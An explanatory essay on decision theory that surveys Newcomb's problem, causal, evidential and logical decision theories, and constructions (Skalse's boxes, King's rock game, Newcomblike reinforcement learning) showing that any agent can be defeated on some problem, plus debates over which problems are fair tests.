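# Whether Any Agent Can Be Rational Across All Problems, and What Testing Can Show

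## What it means to be rational on a problem

A theory of rational choice is a general account of how to decide what to do or believe, given what one knows and wants. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many such theories, often hoping to find one that is right for every problem. One family of arguments against this possibility is that, for any method of choosing or learning, someone can construct a problem on which it does worse than some rival. Whether this means that no agent can be fully rational depends on what "rational" and "worse" mean, and the arguments are much stronger under some definitions than others.

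### Agents, problems and payoffs

An agent is anything that maps what it has observed to a choice or a prediction. A person, a program, and a rule as crude as "always take the umbrella" are all agents. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) represents an agent as a mathematical function that takes the history so far and returns either the next action or a probability for each possible action. The definition does not depend on how the agent works inside.

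A decision problem consists of a set of options, what the agent knows, and a rule that fixes the payoff of each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is 30%. Her payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome. Suppose a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10 to her, a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and getting soaked is worth 0.

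A decision theory is a general rule that picks out the permissible options in any decision problem. The orthodox one tells the agent to choose an option with the highest expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an option, the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, and P(S if A) is the probability of S if the agent takes A. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Taking it comes to 8, so she takes it. If the chance of rain were 10%, leaving it would come to 9, and she should leave it.

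An environment is a process that keeps responding to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. A rule for choosing actions can do very well in one environment and poorly in a similar one. In a game that Legg and Hutter use as an illustration, someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins, and each time the player guesses the number of heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one wins half the rounds, and no strategy does better. If both coins land heads 90% of the time, always guessing one wins only 18% of rounds, while always guessing two wins 81%.

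### Three standards

Coherence, the least demanding standard, requires only that an agent's beliefs and preferences not conflict with one another. In an example from Pacuit's lecture slides *Rationality* (2011), someone fails this standard by picking x from a menu of x, y and z, but y from a menu of only x and y. No ranking of the three options produces both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality in this sense, one that sets aside whether the agent's values and beliefs are reasonable.

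Many arguments for expected utility show that an agent who breaks the rules of expected utility will, in some sequence of choices, accept a result that is certainly worse than another it could have had. But as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in an essay on rationality and "winning", these arguments establish only that a sensible agent acts *as if* it had some probabilities and utilities, and they don't settle which probabilities those should be.

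By a stricter standard, an agent is rational if it chose well given its information. This depends on its evidence and on reasonable assumptions about what that evidence supports, but not on luck. By the success standard, an agent is rational on a problem if no other agent in its place would do better. The philosopher David Gauthier held a version of this view. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes his proposal that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if its holder can expect it to yield no less utility than any alternative disposition.

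Buying a lottery ticket can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1,000,000, so buyers lose $1 on average. A man dreams of a number, concludes that it has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and buys the ticket. His choice is coherent, because the ticket would be a bargain at those odds. It is a bad choice given his information, because dreams are no evidence about lotteries. His number then wins, leaving him far richer than a neighbour who sensibly kept her $2.

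Almost nobody would call the neighbour irrational. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, uses the lottery to make the same point, that the rational action and the best-paying action can differ when information is incomplete. Legg and Hutter give another example. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, and the player gets the note by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering "Yes" every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer on the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

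So a defender of the success standard cannot mean success on a single draw. Greene's version compares average payoffs when the agent's probabilities match the real chances. This removes the effects of luck and false belief, so the lottery is no longer a counterexample, because people who buy tickets do worse on average than people who don't. For ordinary problems, the success standard then leads to the same verdict as judging whether the agent chose well given their information.

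### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides them, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which 99% of her past forecasts were right. The agent knows all of this.

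Which action is rational can depend on the "if" in P(S if A). It made no difference in the umbrella case, because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the rain, but it matters in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so he should not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. "More likely" can mean that an action helps bring a state about, or merely that it is evidence for that state.

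An agent that follows evidential decision theory rates each option by what choosing it is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory rates an option by what it causes. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the chance that it is full. An agent that follows this theory takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty.

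Logical decision theory rates an option by what follows if the agent's own decision rule outputs it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a rational algorithm as one that selects whichever logical output of itself yields the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is a detailed version of this approach. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor in effect has a model of the agent's rule. If the rule outputs "one box", the model very probably did too, so an agent following logical decision theory takes one box.

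A second problem is needed to distinguish logical theory from evidential theory. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent following the standard version of evidential theory doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Some refinements of the theory avoid this result. The causal agent smokes, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares so does the logical agent, because a lesion is not a model of anyone's decision rule.

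Defenders of causal theory have always known that one-boxers end up richer. They reply that Newcomb's problem rewards an irrational choice, and that the one-boxer too would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Greene seems right that the two camps are comparing different things. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more if the prediction is held fixed and only the act varies. But if the whole decision theory varies, the prediction changes with it, and the theories that lead to one-boxing earn far more. The success standard compares agents, including how predictable they are. Anyone who judges only the act will find that an agent who chooses rationally can do worse than one who doesn't, even when no luck is involved.

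### Two claims that sound alike

We can use these agents and problems to separate two easily confused claims: that every agent fails at least one problem, and that there is a single problem every agent fails. We say an agent fails a problem if some rival does better on it on average. If half of all people have the lesion, regardless of their decision theory, the chance of escaping the cancer is 50%, which is worth $500,000.

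| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | takes both boxes: $11,000 | smokes: $501,000 |
| Evidential agent | takes one box: $990,000 | refrains: $500,000 |

The rows of the table show that each agent fails a problem, since the causal agent fails Newcomb's problem and the evidential agent fails the lesion. The columns show that neither problem defeats both agents, since each problem has an agent that does best on it. In this small example, it is therefore true that for every agent there is a problem it fails, but false that there is a problem every agent fails. Logicians say that these two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers.

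If failing a problem means doing worse than some other agent, it is rare for every agent to fail the same problem. When the agents' results take only finitely many values, at least one agent gets the highest result and so does not fail. The exceptions are unusual, such as an offer to pay you whatever whole number of dollars you name, where someone else could always name a larger number.

The table does not prove the claim for agents in general. It has only two rows, and a logical agent added as a third would match the best result in both columns. Proving the general claim requires a recipe for defeating any agent. The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* (LDT is logical decision theory) offers one and concludes that no agent is rational in every problem. It adds that humans, as a special case, "can never be rational". This follows if it means that humans can't be rational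 on every problem, but the argument doesn't support the stronger claim that they can't be rational on any.

### What "across all problems" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory holds that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, realistic or not. A theory addresses a problem if it gives advice for it, which is a much weaker requirement than doing best on it. People who want more than advice have proposed at least four different requirements.

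The most ambitious standard of rationality is never to be beaten on any problem. Skalse's target is a theory whose followers do at least as well as any other agent on every problem that counts as fair. One fair problem where another agent does better is enough to show that a theory fails to meet this standard.

A weaker goal is to do best on average. An agent can meet it while losing on some problems, but the result depends on how much weight each problem gets. In the table above, the evidential agent is $979,000 ahead on Newcomb's problem and $1,000 behind on the lesion problem, so it has the highest average unless lesion problems are more than 979 times as common. Legg and Hutter want an average over infinitely many environments. They note that these cannot all be weighted equally, so they give more weight to simpler ones. The ranking of agents depends on this assumption about how much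 each environment matters.

One might also define rationality as success in the long run. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with an agent that explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round forever. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead afterward. DiGiovanni and Clifton object that long-run guarantees assume unlimited chances to try again, and some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, an explorer that dies in round 50 never reaches the rounds that earn 1.0.

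Finally, one can ask which agent is best within a stated class of problems, or which program is best among those a given machine can run. Yudkowsky and Soares limit the class to problems whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or is predicted to do, and exclude those that directly reward or punish a decision procedure. Greene sets a similar limit and suspects that no theory is best on every problem within it, though he treats the question as open.

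### Computable rules and diagonal arguments

Many of the impossibility results concern only computable agents. A rule is computable if some program can carry it out and always finishes. Any rule that a real machine follows is computable, but mathematics also includes many rules that are not. Legg and Hutter restrict their environments to computable ones as well, which still allows for chance. The rule "heads with probability one half" is computable, even though no program generates a typical endless record of coin tosses.

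The results mostly rest on a diagonal argument, which takes a rule and constructs a case where that rule goes wrong. The mathematician Georg Cantor used one to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the sequences are written one to a row, taking the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row, and so on down the diagonal, and flipping each one, gives a new sequence. It differs from every row in at least one place, so the list is missing it. To apply the method to an agent, the builder of the problem works out what the agent's rule selects in a certain situation, then sets the payoffs so that this selection is wrong. Unlike Newcomb's problem, which needs a predictor who can foresee what a particular person will do, a diagonal argument requires only that the builder can compute the rule's output. Skalse observes that anyone able to use the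 rule must be able to do that too.

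## How to build a problem that defeats a given agent

For any decision theory XDT, Skalse uses two boxes to build a problem, DP(XDT), that defeats it. The payoffs in DP(XDT) depend on what XDT recommends there. Skalse supposes that no rival ever beats XDT on a fair problem, then uses DP(XDT) to derive a contradiction.

The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take either box but not both. Whoever filled the boxes had already worked out what XDT permits in this situation. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it. The agent knows all of this.

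This is a diagonal argument, so the builder doesn't need to foresee what the agent will do. The contents of the opaque box depend only on XDT, whether the person choosing follows XDT, follows another theory or tosses a coin. Everyone therefore has the same options in DP(XDT), whereas causal decision theorists sometimes complain that Newcomb's problem gives one-boxers better options than it gives everyone else.

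If XDT is computable, it can give advice about a problem that mentions XDT without circularity. The builder writes a description of the problem, including the rule for filling the box, and runs XDT on that description. The program always finishes, and the builder then fills the box. XDT can't find its own answer by running itself, because each run would start another without end.

### Three possible answers

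Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. That leaves three cases.

Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box. The opaque box then holds $2,000, and a follower of XDT leaves with $1,000. A follower of YDT, a rival theory that recommends the opaque box, leaves with $2,000.

Suppose instead that XDT permits only the opaque box. That box is empty, so the follower gets nothing, and a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

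Finally, suppose XDT permits either box. Since it permits the opaque one, the opaque one is empty. A rival who always takes the transparent box is sure of $1,000. A follower of XDT who takes the opaque box with probability p averages $1,000 × (1 − p), or $500 if she tosses a fair coin. She could match the rival by always taking the transparent box, but XDT also allows her to leave with the empty one. Following XDT is therefore not enough to guarantee that she does as well as the rival. (The paper says at this point that a follower could take the opaque box and find $2,000, which contradicts its own rule for filling the box. The argument survives the slip.)

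Adding exceptions to a theory doesn't protect it from every problem of this kind. If XDT permits only the transparent box, a revised theory, XDT+, could match XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it would require taking the opaque box. Followers of XDT+ would get $2,000 in DP(XDT), because the contents still depend on XDT. But XDT+ has its own problem, DP(XDT+), in which the opaque box holds $2,000 only if XDT+ forbids taking it. The exception doesn't cover this problem, and the same three cases apply to it. Another exception would only lead to another problem. A single clause covering the whole series would also fail, because the resulting theory would still be one definite rule that a builder could run like any other.

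The advice of some theories depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence. The builder must then know the prior as well as the theory, and puts $2,000 in the opaque box only if the theory forbids agents with that prior from taking it. The rival can have the same prior and differ only in the rule it follows.

An agent needs no intelligence to win on such a problem. Say one agent always takes the transparent box, which holds $1,000, and another always takes the opaque box. If the builder uses the first agent's rule to decide what goes in the opaque box, that box holds $2,000, and the second agent wins by $1,000. If the builder uses the second agent's rule, the opaque box is empty, and the first agent wins by $1,000.

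### Agents that randomise

Randomising is often a good defence against prediction, though it may not work in every problem. Suppose a host forecasts which of two boxes an agent will take and puts $100 in the other one. A predictable agent gets nothing, while one that tosses a coin wins the $100 half the time.

By June 2012, a user called drnickbone had already posted a way around this defence on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Problematic Problems for TDT* targets timeless decision theory (TDT), an early form of logical decision theory. In the post, a host who always tells the truth presents an agent with ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1 million, and she may take exactly one. Before she came in, the host simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem and determined which box it was least likely to take. He put the million in that box or, if several tied, in the lowest-numbered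 of them.

Ten probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be above 10%, so the TDT agent takes the winning box at most 10% of the time. It does best by picking each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, and the money goes into box 1. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and win the million with certainty. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%, while anyone else could still win every time.

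For this to work, the host must know the TDT agent's exact probabilities. If he estimated them by running the simulation many times and counting the choices, the ten counts would almost never be equal, and the money would go into whichever box happened to be chosen least often. Other agents would then have no good way to tell which box that was, and hardly any advantage over the TDT agent.

The other problem in the post is closer to Newcomb's. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1 million only if a simulated TDT agent took the opaque box alone. The agent may take one box or both. A TDT agent treats its own choice as linked to the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. An evidential agent does the same, because it can work out what the simulated agent did, so its own choice gives it no further evidence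 about the contents. If the transparent box held just under $1 million, the TDT agent would still leave it behind, and the causal agent would make almost twice as much.

The reasoning that makes logical agents rich in Newcomb's problem can also cost them money. But this trick doesn't work against every theory. If the host simulates a causal agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. The ten-box problem is more general, because it works against any agent whose choice probabilities the host can compute exactly.

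### Playing against a copy

A problem can also defeat an agent by pairing it with an opponent instead of a host who fills boxes, as in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, which Christopher King published on LessWrong on 6 November 2024. The post adapts the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing. In Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a causal proposer simulates a logical responder, finds that it rejects anything below $9, and offers $9. According to Arbital, the case of two logical agents is less straightforward.

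King makes the two roles identical. Each player names a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the amounts total $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. The players know the rules and who they are facing. A rock with "$9" painted on it counts as a player that always names $9.

The best reply to the rock is $1. In King's view, a logical agent gives that reply, so the rock earns $9. A logical agent in the rock's place faces another logical agent and averages at most $5, so the rock does better on this problem.

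For any agent X, King's general proof chooses a problem that defeats it, based on what X does against the $9 rock. If X always names $1, the problem is a game against a copy of X. X averages at most $5 in that game, while the $9 rock would get $9 in its place. If X sometimes names more than $1, the problem is a game against the rock. X gets nothing whenever it names more than $1, so it averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time.

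Some of the post's commenters thought that a logical agent could avoid defeat by randomising, so that opponents gain nothing by being greedy. Suppose X names $1 against the rock 55% of the time and asks for more otherwise. The rock now averages only $4.95, less than the $5 each player gets from an equal split. King replies that X now falls under the other half of the proof. Against the same rock, X averages $0.55, while the $1 rock still gets $1. Refusing an unfair demand can be worth the lost money if it changes what opponents demand, but it can't change what a rock demands.

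The $5 limit holds if both copies of X are in exactly the same position. They must then have the same average payoff, even if each randomises separately, and the two payoffs never add up to more than $10, so neither copy can average more than $5. The limit can fail if the copies can tell their seats apart, although King says that it holds whatever the rules are. Suppose that when X meets a copy of itself, it names $9 in the left-hand seat and $1 in the right-hand seat. The copy on the left then gets $9, the same as the rock would have got there.

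The proof is easy to repair, and its general conclusion holds without the assumption of symmetry. Since the two seats together yield at most $10, X averages $5 or less in at least one of them, and the builder can choose that seat for the contest. In the example, this is the right-hand seat, where X gets $1. A $9 rock in that seat would get $9, provided that X still names $1 against a rock. If X names more than $1 against the rock in either seat, a game in which X plays the rock from that seat defeats X.

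King argues that a logical agent could not win by copying the rock and naming $9, because a logical opponent would recognise that the agent had chosen to imitate the rock, or had built a robot to do so, and would refuse to give way. Only a rock that nobody had put there for the purpose would get the $9. The payoff depends on how a player came to name $9 as well as on the number itself, which is one reason commenters called the game unfair.

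### Learning from experience

So far the agents have followed fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that a common type of agent that learns from its results can't always learn to stop losing money. Reinforcement learning programs improve by trying actions and observing the rewards. The ones in this paper keep a running estimate of the reward from each action. Over time they choose the action with the highest estimate more and more reliably, but they still try the others occasionally.

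In the environments that Bell and colleagues study, rewards depend on both the agent's actions and its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action. Their example is a self-driving car. If the car chose a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers didn't know which, careful driving would presumably look better, because it would prevent accidents without adding much time to journeys. But if every car of that type is known to be careful, other drivers may cut it off more often, making its journeys longer and removing some of the safety benefits.

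A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both pays 15 or 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how each random choice will turn out. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The expected rewards are:

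One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because an agent following it would earn 15 any time it took both boxes instead. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates for all the actions become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In this example, a learner that takes one box 95% of the time earns an average of 9.5 when it takes one box and 14.5 when it experiments with both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor responds by filling the opaque box less often, and the rewards of both actions fall. By the time the learner takes both boxes 95% of the time, doing so earns only 5.5, but one-boxing earns 0.5, so the learner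 does not switch back. An agent that always took one box would earn 10 in the same environment.

The loss can be much larger. In another of the paper's examples, action A always pays 1 more than action B, but both payoffs drop steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. If p is the probability of taking A, then B pays −100(p − ½)². The best policy takes A 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes A, and it averages −24.

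A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the traveller. Death can predict the traveller's policy but not his random choices. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. This is also the best policy, with an average of 5. But a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest current estimate never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on this policy. As long as it keeps exploring, it can't settle on any other policy either.

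The theorem also depends on how the agent learns and how the predictor works. If a learner stops experimenting, the actions it still takes must yield equal rewards, but those it has abandoned could yield more. It could therefore settle on always taking one box. If the predictor forecasts each choice with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. With 99% accuracy and the usual prizes, one-boxing pays far more on average, so the agent would learn to take one box.

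Unlike Skalse's boxes, which are designed for a particular agent, this version of Newcomb's problem is a single environment that defeats every learner that meets the theorem's conditions. It doesn't defeat every possible agent. Bell and colleagues note earlier work on learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. These learners generally end up with the best policy among those they consider, so they could learn to take one box.

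### Where the winners lose

For Skalse's construction, the builder needs to know the theory's answer and sometimes the agent's prior. The other constructions use the agent's exact probabilities, a copy of the agent, or a predictor that responds to its policy. In every case, the agent that wins on the constructed problem loses on another, often one of the same type.

| Problem | Loser's result | Winner's result | Where this winner loses |
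|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse's boxes, when XDT permits only the transparent one | XDT: $1,000 | Always take the opaque box: $2,000 | On the boxes built from its own rule, it gets $0 and an agent that takes the transparent box gets $1,000 |
| Ten boxes from *Problematic Problems for TDT* | TDT: 10% chance of $1 million | Always take box 1: $1 million | If the host simulates this rule instead, the money is in box 2 |
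| King's game against a copy of X, when X gives way to rocks | X: at most $5 | $9 rock: $9 | Against another $9 rock, it gets $0 and a $1 rock gets $1 |
| Newcomb's problem in Bell and colleagues, with a learner that settles | Learner: 5 | Always take one box: 10 | If a fair coin decides whether the opaque box is full, it averages 5 and an agent that takes both averages 10 |

In the coin-toss version, the boxes' contents no longer depend on the agent's policy, and taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. The learner that did badly against the predictor discovers this from experience, but the agent that always takes one box never does, because it ignores its rewards.

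## Whether such problems are fair tests of rationality

Losing a rigged game doesn't show that an agent is irrational, so people who judge decision theories by their results usually compare them only on fair problems. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on how it arrives at the choice. For example, a problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. It would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents who pick X because it comes before Y in the alphabet, since an agent who picked X for the money would make the same choice and get nothing.

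Greene similarly requires that the terms of a reward or punishment not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths are no evidence against the theory. Likewise, if someone poisons every patient who takes a flu drug in a trial, and nobody else, the results are no evidence that the drug doesn't treat flu.

### Applying the definition

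Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor, however closely she examines an agent's brain or program, uses what she finds only to forecast the choice. Anyone who predictably takes one box can expect the million, whatever their reasons. But the definition must also require that payoffs depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand. Otherwise it would allow a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She also ignores people's reasons, but she pays them for what they would do in a different problem.

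Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that causal decision theorists can accept this wording and still call Newcomb's problem unfair. They take "depends" to mean that the payoff would change if the agent acted differently while the contents of the opaque box stayed the same. On that reading, the payoff depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Evidential theorists can take "depends" to mean that the choice is evidence about the payoff. Schwarz, who defends causal theory, denies that any neutral definition of fairness makes functional decision theory, the detailed version of logical theory, always do better than its rivals. He seems right that each side can define "depends" in a way that supports its own answer.

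Skalse's boxes are also fair under a literal reading of the definition, since they hold the same amounts for every chooser. But the problem is obviously aimed at XDT. Greene's condition is hard to apply here because the problem's terms mention a theory that only some choosers use.

One way to remove the bias is to give each agent boxes built from its own theory. No theory can then earn $2,000, since the opaque box is empty whenever the theory permits taking it. Theories that permit only the transparent box all earn the same $1,000, the most available. However, there is no agreed general way to make this substitution. If one theory does badly on a problem, it may be unclear what the matching problem for another theory would be, or whether there is one.

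Whether a game against a copy is a fair test depends on whose copy it is. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent plays an exact copy of itself. Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal agent treats its copy's action as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the causal agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. A logical agent cooperates and gets 2. This game is fair because any agent that cooperates gets 2 and any agent that defects gets 1.

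King's game is harder to classify. Every player in it faces a copy of the same agent, X. The game would be fair if X responded only to a forecast of the number the other player will name. But King's logical agent gives way to the rock and not to a player imitating the rock, so his version is unfair.

A problem can also be unfair because it responds to what an agent does in other problems. Suppose one program cooperates only with blue-eyed players, which is plainly unfair. A second program ignores eye colour but cooperates only with players who would cooperate with the first. Sensible players cooperate with the first program only if they have blue eyes, so the second in effect rewards blue eyes while responding only to behaviour. Forbidding opponents to respond to behaviour in other problems would exclude the second program, but it would also exclude reasonable opponents, such as one that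 cooperates only with players who would defect against someone who always defects. A compromise is to let opponents respond to behaviour in other fair problems, but then the definition of "fair" refers to itself.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

In "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists posts about it, including an early statement by the user cousin_it and a post in which Chris_Leong asks whether the problem is fair.

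The agent can simulate the predictor and find out what she forecast. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but she can reason about it in general terms. Suppose the agent takes both boxes whenever it knows what is in them, because doing so is then sure to add $1,000. The predictor works out that the agent will simulate her and take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A logical agent too weak to simulate her would take only the opaque box, and if she can foresee this, it gets $1,000,000.

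Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game with the same feature. A human and a powerful agent each write down a dollar amount, under nearly the same rules as in King's game. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is very good at prediction, so he writes $9, expecting it to foresee this and settle for $1. It does, and he leaves with $9. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

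Those who call "agent simulates predictor" fair can argue that the payoff depends only on behaviour, because an agent that would take one box even after learning the forecast could get the million. Opponents can reply that a predictor of limited power can follow some programs and not others. Suppose two agents both take one box, one by a short argument and the other by a computation too long for the predictor to follow. If she forecasts only the first agent's choice correctly, their payoffs differ because of how they reached the same choice.

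One reply is to imagine a long series of rounds in which the predictor bases her forecasts on the results so far. She would eventually learn to expect one-boxing from any agent that kept doing it, whatever its program. That makes the repeated game fair in the long run, but it doesn't settle whether a single game is fair.

Two-boxing might not be a mistake in the formal models that *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses. The agent doesn't know that the predictor's system of reasoning is consistent, and one contributor notes that this could justify taking both boxes. The same contributor still worries that the agent can prove that one-boxing would yield nothing, but can't prove that it would yield the million.

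Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, an early form of logical theory, doubts that defining a class of fair problems is very useful. Dai would instead look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems that people, or the AI systems they build, will meet. If one theory does well against weaker predictors and another does well elsewhere, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and switch between them. Because the agent would still be following a rule, a builder could defeat it with boxes like Skalse's, but by Dai's standard this would matter only if someone were likely to build them.

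It is hard to know which problems are common. Schwarz thinks that problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours. Soares and Fallenstein answer a similar doubt by arguing that the predictor needn't be perfect. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, if the opponent matches the agent's action 90% of the time, cooperating earns 1.8 on average (0.9 × 2), while defecting earns 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). They think an artificial agent could easily find itself in such a game with its own programmers, who know how it works.

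### Whether the agents face the same problem

Skalse considers another defence of XDT, which is to deny that its followers and their rivals are facing the same problem. He describes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- **Physical equivalence:** the situations have the same possible states, actions, consequences and utilities.
- **Experiential equivalence:** the agents make the same observations before they choose.
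- **Epistemic equivalence:** the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Agents in the same physical situation usually see the same things and so usually end up with the same beliefs. Skalse's boxes are an exception. Suppose Ann knows that she follows XDT but hasn't yet worked out what it permits. She reasons that if she takes the opaque box, XDT must permit this, so the box will be empty. Beth follows YDT, so she can't infer anything about XDT from her own choice. If she works out that XDT forbids taking the opaque box, she expects to find $2,000 in it.

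If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, Ann and Beth face different problems. Beth's $2,000 then doesn't show that YDT beats XDT on any one problem, so Skalse's argument fails.

But this defence also rules out some familiar comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an evidential agent and a causal agent each know their own theory and can work out what they will do. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent is 99% sure that the opaque box is full, and the causal agent is 99% sure that it is empty. They therefore face different problems, so the gap between their expected winnings of $990,000 and $11,000 no longer shows that one theory did better. They could face the same problem if neither could predict its own choice. Skalse accepts that some people will find this result undesirable.

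The requirement also seems too strict as stated. If "every proposition" includes propositions about oneself, two agents who know they follow different theories are never epistemically equivalent, even when they are only deciding whether to take an umbrella. Counting only beliefs relevant to the payoffs would solve this, but the two agents in Newcomb's problem would still face different problems.

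Skalse also considers the view that Ann chose correctly even though she earned less. If XDT had permitted the opaque box, the box would have been empty, so a theory that permits only the transparent box does as well for its followers as it can. But Beth presumably chose correctly too, and the rational choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying Ann and Beth face different problems.

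### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Causal theorists similarly complain that two-boxers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor offers them less. The philosopher David Lewis used their opponents' taunt, "Why ain'cha rich?", as the title of a 1981 paper.

Greene quotes a version of the problem by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal side easier to appreciate. On Monday, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing now cannot put money in the account. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer report Joyce's defence that causal theory makes the best of the agent's situation.

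Greene disputes the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. He argues that she rewards agents she predicts will one-box, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. He thinks people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem.

Gauthier and others find that hard to accept. The philosopher Christopher Meacham holds that we have some reason to favour one theory over another if we expect its users to be generally richer. Greene calls theories designed for this kind of success "success-first". They need to do better than evidential theory, which succeeds in Newcomb's problem but not in a version with two transparent boxes. An evidential agent who can see the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually finds only the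 $1,000, like a causal agent.

Success-first theories generally recommend acting on the plan that was best from some earlier point of view, but it's hard to say which one. Gauthier proposes carrying out a plan if adopting it at some earlier time would have maximised expected utility. Before the forecast, the best plan is to take one box, and afterward it is to take both, so the advice depends on the time chosen. The philosopher Edward McClennen chooses the time when the agent actually resolved to follow the plan. This doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her.

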